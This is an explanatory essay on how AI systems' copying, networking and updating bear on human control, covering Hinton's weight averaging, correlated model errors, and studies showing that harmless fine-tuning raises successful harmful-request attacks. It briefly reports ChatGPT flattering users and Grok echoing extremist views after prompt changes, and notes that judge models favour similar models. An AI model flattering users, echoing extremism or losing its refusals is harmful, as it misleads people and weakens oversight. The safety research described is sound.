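# How AI systems' continual updating and networked operation affect human control and influence

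## What copying, connecting and updating mean for an AI system

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an article for The Atlantic, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) named "connectivity and updatability" as two abilities that set artificial intelligence (AI) apart from any human worker. Connectivity means that machines can exchange information and act together, and updatability means that somebody can change all of them at once.

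Harari gave an example of each. Human drivers are separate people, so two who reach a junction together sometimes misread each other and collide. Self-driving cars could all be connected, so two at the same junction would really be "part of a single algorithm" and much less likely to collide. In medicine, when the World Health Organization identifies a new disease or a laboratory produces a new medicine, nobody can teach every human doctor about it. Even if there were billions of AI doctors, each looking after one patient, they could all be updated in a split second, and they could share their assessments of the disease or medicine with one another.

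Writing about jobs, Harari argues that the two advantages are so large that in some lines of work it might make sense to replace every human with a computer, even if some humans still do the job better. He adapted the article from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*. In the writer Derek Sivers's reading notes on the book, the comparison behind this point is between a collection of human individuals and an integrated network, because comparing one doctor with one machine misses what the network adds.

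A larger argument about whether people will stay in control of AI also starts from the same two abilities. It needs more exact terms, because Harari's examples mix several different things.

### Models, weights, copies and agents

A chatbot that a company offers to millions of people is built around a model, in this case a large neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes such a network as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain. Data passes through the layers, and each one turns it into something more abstract. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. The model is defined by its weights and its architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers and connections.

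Training sets the weights. Software feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. A chatbot learns mostly from text. It is first trained to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Programmers do not write these skills into the model by hand. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

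To deploy a trained model, or put it to use, the company loads its weights onto many computers, and each running instance is a copy. Users see one chatbot, but their messages go to whichever copy has room. The choice of copy makes no difference because all copies of one version have identical weights, though answers can still vary because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Additional copies need no training of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risk, contrasts this with human experts, each of whom has to be educated from the start. It also warns against simply counting copies, because each one needs hardware, energy and maintenance, and may not do much useful work without the right local information, tools or permissions.

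*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that a model's weights usually stay fixed after deployment, so a chatbot does not ordinarily learn from the people who talk to it. It can refer back to something a user wrote ten minutes earlier because the software sends the earlier conversation to the model again with each new message.

The chatbot is also more than its model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" to mean one or more models together with components such as a user interface or a content filter. The chatbot has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and that users normally do not see. The company may also let the software look up documents and add them to what the model receives. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* places both outside the model, since neither consists of weights. This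 distinction matters for updates because a company can change what its chatbot tells millions of people without changing any weights.

An agent is a model with tools and a goal that takes several steps without a human directing each one. If the company lets a copy of its chatbot open web pages, write files and run programs to plan somebody's trip, that copy is working as an agent. Under the Singapore document's definition, an agent may also delegate tasks to other agents, which matters for connectivity.

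### Telling the three capacities apart

The output of one copy can be written as f(w, x), where w is the weights and x is everything the copy receives: the system prompt, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has looked up.

Copying means running f with the same w in many places. Connecting means feeding one copy's output into another's x, or having several copies act on the same outside thing, such as a shared database. Updating means changing how the deployed system behaves by changing w, the instructions and stored memory that go into x, or the tools around the model.

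An AI system learns from use only if its conversations themselves change how it behaves later. Researchers call this continual learning when it happens during use and leaves earlier abilities intact. It is usually done by repeatedly updating the model's weights.

The chatbot's copies can run without being connected, and they can be connected without being updated. Suppose one user asks about a rash while another asks about a lease. Two copies with the same weights answer them, and no information passes between the copies. Now suppose the company sets up one copy as an agent that divides a research task among ten others and merges their findings. The agent and the other copies exchange messages, but w doesn't change, so the next task starts with nothing from this one unless the software has saved some notes.

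Or suppose a doctor tells the company that the chatbot gives an outdated dose for a drug. An employee adds a line to the system prompt, and from the next message on, every copy has the corrected dose in its prompt. This is close to Harari's example of the new medicine, but the chatbot doesn't learn the dose from use, because people find it and add it to the prompt.

Copying a model does not guarantee that its developer can update the copies either. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall such models after release. They also have no way to change the copies people are running. Updating every copy at once therefore requires one organisation to run all the copies, or at least control the software on them, and Harari's example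 of AI doctors depends on this.

Copying and updating are in some tension. If each copy of the chatbot changed its own weights in response to its users, the copies would soon differ, and a change that suited one might not suit another. One solution is for the copies to pool what they have learned, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton regards as a decisive advantage of digital networks over brains.

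### Harari's cars on real streets

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now operates something close to the fleet that Harari imagined. According to Waymo (2023), the company uses experience from the whole fleet to develop new software, tests each release and then installs it on every car, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". The comparison is not literal, because engineers must train and test the new software before other cars can benefit from a difficulty that one car met.

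On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. This is a sensible precaution in ordinary conditions, but that day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a concentrated burst of requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledged delays that added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

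In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may mean moving certain cars before others, which Smith observed is hard if the company's approach treats each car "as independent rather than as part of a broader system". Smith was partly speculating about the causes, but the pictures are evidence against a quick reading of Harari's junction example. The cars had the same driving software and were in contact with the same company, and they still got in one another's way. Copies of one program act as a single algorithm at a junction only if somebody also builds the coordination between them.

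But the episode also showed an advantage of updatability, because Waymo could direct and update its whole fleet in a way no city could with its human drivers. It directed the cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and began sending every car an update with information about regional power cuts.

Waymo's recalls of 2026 show that cars running the same program can share both its faults and their fixes. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because the software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) cites the US road safety regulator's finding that all of the recalled cars had the fault. A human driver's bad habit, by contrast, stays with that driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports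 two more recalls, issued on one day in November, each apparently covering the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other a failure to stay stopped when police gave hand signals. Waymo had fixed one of the two problems through software before it filed the notice, but had no finished remedy for the other.

The freeway problem is the more instructive one because it was so similar to June's. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, without collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew freeway trips across the country. Delivering an update to thousands of cars is evidently easier than finding one that works, which can take months. Until then, the quickest update is one that removes an ability. These incidents don't settle whether the fleet is safer than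 the human drivers it replaces. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a fleet can have a good average safety record even if all its cars share a fault.

### From the capacities to a loss of control

The argument about control has four premises:

1. AI systems can be copied, connected and updated at scales that people cannot match.
2. These capacities improve the prediction of people, meaning forecasts of what they will think, choose or do.
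3. The capacities improve the persuasion of people, meaning success in changing what they believe or do by communicating with them.
4. Human control of AI depends on things that the first three weaken, such as time to check a change before it takes effect, and judgement that the system has not already shaped.

If all four hold, people's control over AI systems, including the ability to stop or change them, should shrink as the systems spread.

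Harari's article contains something like each premise. It describes bots that could find out people's fears and cravings and "press our emotional buttons", and it expects authority to move from individuals to "networked machines". In a National Geographic interview, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?* (Worrall, 2018), Harari added that algorithms might come to understand people better than they understand themselves. He attributed these powers in the interview to growing knowledge of the brain and body, computing power and masses of personal data. He did not derive them from connectivity and updatability, so the step from the first premise to the second and third needs separate evidence.

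Each premise can also be false even if the others are true. The first premise is plainly true of copying, but people can also connect and update, only more slowly. A medical bulletin can reach every doctor in a country within a day, though each doctor must still read, understand and remember it. How far AI systems exceed people in these two capacities depends on what companies build, as the blocked robotaxis showed.

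The second could fail even with perfect copying and connection. The company behind the chatbot can pool records of millions of conversations, but if people's choices depend mostly on circumstances that never come up in a conversation, more records will add little.

A system that predicts people well may still be unable to persuade them. A forecaster may know that somebody will vote for a certain party and have no idea how to change that vote. The third premise can also be read in two ways. It could mean that each conversation with the chatbot becomes more persuasive, or that each conversation is no more persuasive than a leaflet but there are vastly more of them. Copying alone could make the second reading true.

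The fourth premise is the hardest to pin down, partly because it doesn't specify whose control is at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In 2018 Harari feared nearly the opposite, that AI would probably always obey its masters and so a small elite could use it to dominate everyone else. A company that can rewrite its chatbot overnight has kept control in the report's sense, even if its users have lost control in the way Harari feared.

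Connection and rapid change could make AI systems hard to supervise even if the systems were poor at predicting and persuading people, so the premise does not rest entirely on the second and third, either. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that control over one system in a network may matter little when other systems make their own decisions. It adds that a system which keeps adjusting its own parameters can change faster than even a daily human review can track, so that people find out about changes only afterwards. That second point applies fully only to systems that learn during use, which the chatbot with fixed weights does not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes autonomy, scale, speed and opacity as central to how AI systems affect control, and says the effect can be positive or negative. Waymo's control over its cars depended on connection when it ordered the whole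 fleet to park.

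## How copies of a model share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, began warning about AI in 2023. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, a report on a lecture that October, he had two reasons. Chatbots had improved very quickly, and digital systems scale better than brains because people can copy them and the copies can share information.

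In the abstract of another lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes a trade-off in hardware. Digital computers use a lot of energy and must be made very precisely, but different machines can run exactly the same model. The model survives even if all of those machines fail, as long as somebody has stored the weights. The alternative is a low-power analog computer that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. Its knowledge would disappear when the machine failed, so Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal".

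In an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that seeing all the connection strengths in another person's brain would be no use, because that person's neurons work slightly differently and are connected differently. People therefore have to pass on knowledge by saying or doing things that others can learn to imitate, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". Digital copies of a model can share knowledge faster, because thousands of them can study thousands of different datasets and then average the changes in their weights. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

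In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) doubted that analog hardware would be so hard to copy. Scanning a chip might recover more of its knowledge than imitation alone, and imitation could then improve the inexact copy. That may be right about future chips, but nobody can yet read out the connection strengths of a living human brain, so Hinton's contrast with people still holds.

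### One copy's lesson, every copy's weights

Before copies can share a change, each has to work out what change to make. Hinton likes to explain this with a network that labels pictures as "bird" or "not bird". In an interview with Mounk, *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he began with an obvious but impractical method. It starts with random weights, makes one of them slightly bigger, and runs a few hundred pictures through the network to see whether the labels get better or worse. It keeps the change if they get better, reverses it if they get worse, and goes on to the next weight. The test needs a few hundred pictures because a change that helps the network label one bird may make it worse at labelling others. Even with only a billion weights, this could take billions of years.

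Backpropagation uses calculus to find, for all the weights in a network at once, which way each should move. The software compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers. On the programme StarTalk, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton compared this to tying elastic between the output and the right answer, then passing the pull back from layer to layer.

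With several copies, the procedure runs as follows:

1. All N copies start with the same weights, w.
2. Each copy receives different data.
3. Each copy computes the change that would suit its own data. Call these changes Δ1, Δ2 and so on up to ΔN.
4. The copies exchange their changes, and the software averages them.
5. Every copy adds the average to w, so the copies are identical again and ready for another round.

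In symbols:

new w = w + (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + ΔN) / N

Hinton sometimes speaks of averaging the copies' weights and sometimes of averaging the changes to them. The result is the same because all the copies started from the same weights, w.

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts how many minutes a taxi ride will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by w. Two copies of the model start with w = 2. Copy A is trained on a 1 km ride that took 3 minutes, for which the model predicted 2. Copy B is trained on a 2 km ride that took 5 minutes, for which the model predicted 4. A standard learning rule changes the weight by a small fraction, say a tenth, of the error times the distance. Copy A's change is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and copy B's is 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The copies average these changes and each adds the result, 0.15, to its weight, which becomes 2.15. Copy A would now predict 4.3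 minutes for the 2 km ride, which is closer to the actual 5 minutes than its earlier prediction of 4, although it was never trained on that ride.

A single copy given both rides would also have reached 2.15 after one step on their average. In this simplest form, averaging gives the same result as giving all the data to one copy, and it takes less time because the copies work in parallel.

Averaging dilutes what any one copy has learned. Copy B's ride alone would have set the weight to 2.2, but copy B ended up with 2.15. If one copy in a thousand meets something new, and the other copies' data produce no change in the same weights, every copy receives a thousandth of the change that the new data would have produced alone. In a podcast interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton called the procedure "very democratic", and a copy that is alone in learning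 something has little influence on the result. For the model to retain a rare fact, the fact has to appear many times in the data, or the developers have to make it count for more.

### How much a trillion bits can carry

In the same excerpt, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In the *Diary of a CEO* interview, he says that a sentence contains maybe 100 bits and that two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second.

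A trillion bits is equivalent to 10 billion sentences, which would take a person about 3,200 years to say at 10 bits a second. If the copies exchange a trillion bits every second, they share information 100 billion times faster than people. Hinton's own figures are lower and vary widely. In the *Diary of a CEO* transcript, he says the copies are "billions of times better" at sharing information, while the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, from June 2025, uses the phrase "millions of times more efficient". The actual speed depends on the cables connecting the copies. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits. At that size, sending changes for all the weights in a trillion-weight model would take 160 seconds over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second.

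A trillion bits of weight changes can carry far less information than 10 billion sentences. Suppose one copy of a model reads a sentence that corrects the dose of a drug. The resulting update may change a trillion numbers, but any other copy with the same weights could compute all of those changes from the sentence. The changes therefore contain no more new information than the sentence does, which is about 100 bits on Hinton's figure, and the first copy could have sent the sentence instead. Two copies that had both read the same page would exchange a trillion bits each and learn nothing from each other.

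The comparison also understates how much human speech can convey. A sentence can be short because listeners use what they already know to work out what it implies. For example, "the bridge is closed" is enough to change the plans of a whole town.

Averaging saves study time. For a thousand doctors to learn what is in a thousand journals, each doctor has to read all of them. A thousand copies of a model can read one journal each and pool the changes as they read. This is a very large advantage, but some of it only makes up for how many examples networks seem to need. Hinton pointed out in the StarTalk interview that a big language model has about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a brain, but gets thousands of times more experience than a person, who lives for only 2 or 3 billion seconds. Hinton concluded that the two are solving different problems, since a brain must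 learn as much as it can from each experience, while a network must pack a huge amount of experience into relatively few connections.

### Where averaging fails

Two models' weights can be averaged only if the models have the same architecture, because otherwise a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. Averaging can still fail when the architectures match, because corresponding units may play different roles. For example, two small networks might each subtract one positive number, y, from another, x, using two units between input and output. In the first network, unit 1 passes on x, which the output adds, and unit 2 passes on y, which the output subtracts. In the second network, the units' roles are swapped. Both networks always give the right answer, but if their weights are averaged, each unit receives half of x and half of y, and the output weights of +1 and −1 cancel to zero,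 so the averaged network outputs 0 whatever the input.

Networks that start from different random weights often end up mismatched in this way, because which unit takes which job depends partly on chance. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan and colleagues (2017) trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on a separate set of 600 examples, and then averaged their weights. The average did better than either network alone when both had started from the same random weights, but it did badly when they had started from different ones.

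Copies of one version of a model start from identical weights. If they learn separately for long, their weights diverge and averaging them becomes less reliable. Developers avoid this during training by averaging often, commonly after every step.

Hinton's account therefore fits how developers train a large model, but it fits poorly with what happens after release. Because a deployed chatbot's weights usually stay fixed, its copies have no changes to average. The company may use some of the conversations to train a later version, but people decide what training data to include and when to release the new version.

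Some deployed copies do share what they learn, through a method called federated learning that McMahan and colleagues introduced. Each phone computes weight changes from its own user's data and sends only those changes to a server, which averages them and sends back an improved model. Google has used this method for the word suggestions on its phone keyboard, which come from a far smaller model than a chatbot's. A company could in principle do something similar with a large chatbot. But the claim that AI systems already share what they learn better than people do is well supported only for training, and is mostly a forecast for deployed copies.

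### Distillation

Developers move knowledge between models with different architectures through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It resembles the teaching Hinton describes for mortal computers, where a younger machine learns to mimic an older one. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean developed an influential form of distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

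In that form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its best guess. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a dog, 9.9% of being a wolf and 0.1% of being a car. From these percentages, the student can learn that this dog looks something like a wolf and hardly at all like a car, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone. Training adjusts the student's weights over a very large number of examples until its percentages come close to the teacher's. With a chatbot, the probabilities are for each possible next word.

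A student trained only on the teacher's finished text gets less information. If the teacher has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word carries at most about 17 bits, so a million words carry at most about 17 million bits. The student also has to train on all of them. But distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, and an outsider with an ordinary account can collect the text. The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes, as the gears to ascension notes, so two models with different architectures and owners may still share faults.

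### How many copies there can be

Deployed copies of a model can do a great deal of work at once, even if they never pool what they learn. The number of copies depends mostly on computing power, and a rough calculation shows why the computing power used for one training run is enough to run so many.

By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and running it takes about two. Machines that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could therefore process 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the machines could run roughly 100,000 copies at once. The practical number would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time moving data, and long conversations require extra computation.

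Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI chips, reported in *Data Insights* on November 18, 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A given amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If the average agent needed no more computing than it used to, the world could run 4.6 times as many agents. Companies might instead run bigger models or let each agent work longer on a task, and Epoch's figures measure capacity, not the number of copies in use.

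Several writers considered populations of copies long before anyone could run one. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that if human brains were emulated in software, competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group, which people rarely do for an employer. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala listed copying among the cooperative advantages of a digital mind, along with better communication and the direct transfer of skills.

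Nick Bostrom came closest to Hinton's picture in *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Bostrom also recognised that this would require a common format, so not just any two digital minds could swap memories. Developers can now run many copies of a model, but hourly synchronisation would require the copies to learn as they work, which deployed chatbots mostly do not.

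### The cost of sameness

A patient who is unsure about a diagnosis can ask another doctor, who trained elsewhere and has seen different cases. Another copy of one of Harari's AI doctors would have the same weights and probably the same blind spots, so its second opinion may be worth less.

Statistics has a simple answer for judges who each estimate some quantity. Suppose there are N judges whose errors are all equally large on average, with variance s². Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of all N estimates then has an error variance of s²(1 + (N−1)r)/N. The average of n independent judges has an error variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

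n = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

For 1,000 judges and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3.

| Judges (N) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent judges. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 judges to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than one independent judge. The formula is exact for averages but only a guide for yes-or-no votes. In both cases, extra judges cancel out individual errors but not shared ones.

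Copies of one model that receive the same question should be near the bad end of this scale, because their answers differ only through the randomness in how they choose words. Giving them different information or instructions can help. In the StarTalk interview, Hinton cited work by Microsoft in which copies of one AI played different roles, talked to one another and diagnosed patients better than most doctors.

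Different models make many of the same mistakes, so using a different company's model is a weaker remedy than it seems. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that language models' wrong answers were systematically correlated, enough to sort the models into families by their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard of test results, 71 on another and 20 on a task of rating résumés. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

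Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed, which is easy to explain because one was apparently built on the other. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of all the questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Distillation or shared training data could produce such a match, but the test results alone are not enough to determine which.

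More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which suggests that better models may not be better checks on one another. Mistakes in the tests may explain part of this correlation. When the answer key is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such questions make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when it makes few real ones.

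The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, so it is not the r in the formula either. Finding r for a panel also requires knowing how often its members fail on the same questions. Newer work comes closer to measuring this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of AI evaluation panels titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". By the formula, nine judges are worth two when r is about 0.44. The paper also cites *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which found that models used as judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

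Sharing one system can do harm even when that system is better than what it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this for a simple case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same ranking, so an applicant whom the algorithm underrates is underrated by both firms. If they use their own evaluators instead, the second firm has a separate opinion and may notice somebody the first one missed.

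Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two firms can each do better by choosing the same hiring algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet together end up with worse employees than if both had kept their human evaluators. This happens only when the algorithm's accuracy advantage is fairly small. If the advantage is large enough, the firms hire better people by sharing the algorithm than by using separate human evaluators.

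## How deployed systems change after release

A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed between versions, but the chatbot keeps changing. The company rewrites its instructions, the software saves notes about users, and people edit the web pages it looks up. Each change to a chatbot alters either its weights or the part of its input that the user doesn't type.

### Six kinds of change

| What changes | Who changes it | How soon it takes effect | What it reaches | How to undo it |
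|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer | Weeks or months to train, hours or days to release | Every copy the developer runs | Switch back to the old weights |
| System prompt | The company running the chatbot | Minutes | Every copy that uses the prompt | Restore the old text |
| Stored memory | The software or the user | The next conversation | One user or organisation | Correct or delete the note |
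| Looked-up information | Whoever edits the source | The next search | Every copy that finds the source | Correct the source or stop using it |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | The provider, with the customer's data | Hours or days | That customer's copies | Return to the untuned model |
| Weights that learn from use | Training software, from people's reactions | Hours or days | Every copy that shares the weights | Return to saved weights |

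Companies sometimes return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A bank might upload its past letters to customers, for instance, to get a model that writes in the same style. When the provider releases a better model, such customers can either keep the old one and miss the improvements or switch and pay for the tuning again, according to *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A new version therefore doesn't reach everybody at once, even when one company runs all the copies.

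Information that a system looks up is unusual because an outsider can change it. Someone who edits an encyclopedia article may change what several companies' chatbots tell people about its subject. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that an outdated or planted document can make a wrong answer look better supported, because the answer now has a citation.

A company can more easily undo everything a model has learned recently than remove one harmful lesson from its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* observes that a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. A company that saves its model's weights can go back to last week's set. But if the model has learned from a million conversations since then, and a few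 of them taught it something dangerous, going back also erases the useful lessons.

### Grok's instructions and CrowdStrike's file

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or business software. xAI said that early on May 14 someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's usual review. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, add checks on employees who edit them, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

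Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which had brought back some old instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts and were active for 16 hours before the company removed them.

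According to xAI, neither episode involved new weights. Adding a few sentences to the prompt changed how the bot answered anyone on X who addressed it, and removing them reversed the change. The July instructions also show how hard it is to predict a prompt's effects. None of them mentions Hitler, and they caused harm in combination with what users wrote, which whoever restored the instructions could not have read in advance.

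A faulty update to ordinary software showed how much harm one change can do when it reaches many machines at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made the software look for a 21st input where the program supplied only 20, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

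Grok was much easier to repair. xAI runs the bot on its own servers, so the correction reached users as fast as the fault had. Many of the crashed Windows machines could not stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to go to them and delete the faulty file by hand. An AI agent could also do damage that is hard to repair. If a bad instruction led thousands of copies to delete customers' files, restoring the old prompt would stop the deletions but would not recover the files.

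CrowdStrike let customers hold back new versions of the Falcon program until others had tried them, but configuration files went to everyone regardless. These small files got less testing than a new version of the program would have, although they could do as much damage. Developers could easily make the same mistake of testing too little when they change a system prompt, because a one-line edit hardly seems like a new release.

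### Why new training damages old abilities

Continual learning is hard because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts the network's weights to fit the new examples, and the basic procedure does nothing to preserve the weights that earlier skills depend on.

The taxi model from the previous section can show how this happens if it has a second weight:

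minutes = w₁ × kilometres + w₂ × traffic lights

The model's first task is to predict how long rides take on roads without traffic lights, where each kilometre takes 2 minutes. Training brings w₁, the weight on distance, to 2. The weight on the number of lights, w₂, stays at its starting value of 0, because the learning rule changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the number of lights is always 0.

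The second task consists of 1 km rides that pass one traffic light and take 4 minutes. The model initially predicts 2 minutes. Both inputs are 1, so the rule raises both weights by equal amounts until the prediction is right, at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. The model has now lost the first task: it predicts 30 minutes instead of 20 for a 10 km ride without lights. Weights of w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2 would have got both tasks right, but training used only the new rides, which both pairs of weights fit equally well.

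Replay fixes this by mixing some old rides in with the new ones. Whenever w₁ rises above 2, an old ride produces an error that pulls it back down. The rides with a traffic light keep raising w₂, and training settles with w₁ and w₂ both at 2.

Another remedy is to protect the weights that the old task depends on. A method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

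penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The first taxi task depends only on w₁, so the penalty discourages changes to w₁, and training again ends with both weights at 2.

Protection works so well here because w₂ was unused. In a large network, the same weights tend to serve many purposes, so protecting them strongly also makes new tasks harder to learn. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) calls this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Replay has more practical drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues note that it requires storing old data, which may be private, and that generating substitutes for it can introduce errors.

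### What further training does to safety

Models also learn in training to refuse to help with weapons or scams, and later training can weaken this refusal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. They first trained it on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Then they fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems, sent it harmful requests from three standard collections, and had another model judge the replies.

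Fine-tuning a model on harmless maths problems raised the share of attacks that produced an unsafe reply to 66.0%. Fine-tuning on programming raised it to 46.4%, and fine-tuning on judging film reviews raised it to only 6.2%, so a company can't assume that one harmless dataset is as safe as another.

A form of replay worked best overall. It stores some of the safety examples with the raw scores that the safe model gave to possible next words, and it penalises the new model for moving away from those scores. With only 250 stored examples, it cut successful attacks after the maths training to 0.5%. The model solved 22.0% of the maths test problems, against 24.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation did much worse. After the maths training, 44.8% of attacks still succeeded, and on the programming task the method cut the model's score from 20.7% to 8.5%.

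Alssum and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on maths data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. Attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.3% of the time with replay. But some of this gain in safety came from refusing too much, since the replay model also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

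A system that learns from use would go through many rounds of training. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of the same Llama model on one field after another, using 5,000 examples for each of the first three fields. They scored its safety out of 100 by averaging how often it refused harmful requests, how truthful its answers were, and how free they were from social bias.

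| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The SafeAnchor method identifies the directions in which a change to the weights would most affect the model's answers to safety questions. It then removes most or all of the part of each update that lies in those directions. In the taxi model, this would mean removing the change to w₁ and keeping the change to w₂. The method also tests the model after every round and retrains it briefly on safety examples if its refusals have fallen by more than 5%. After three rounds, the model scored 61.4 on its new fields, compared with 62.7 with ordinary training, so the safety measures only slightly reduced what it learned.

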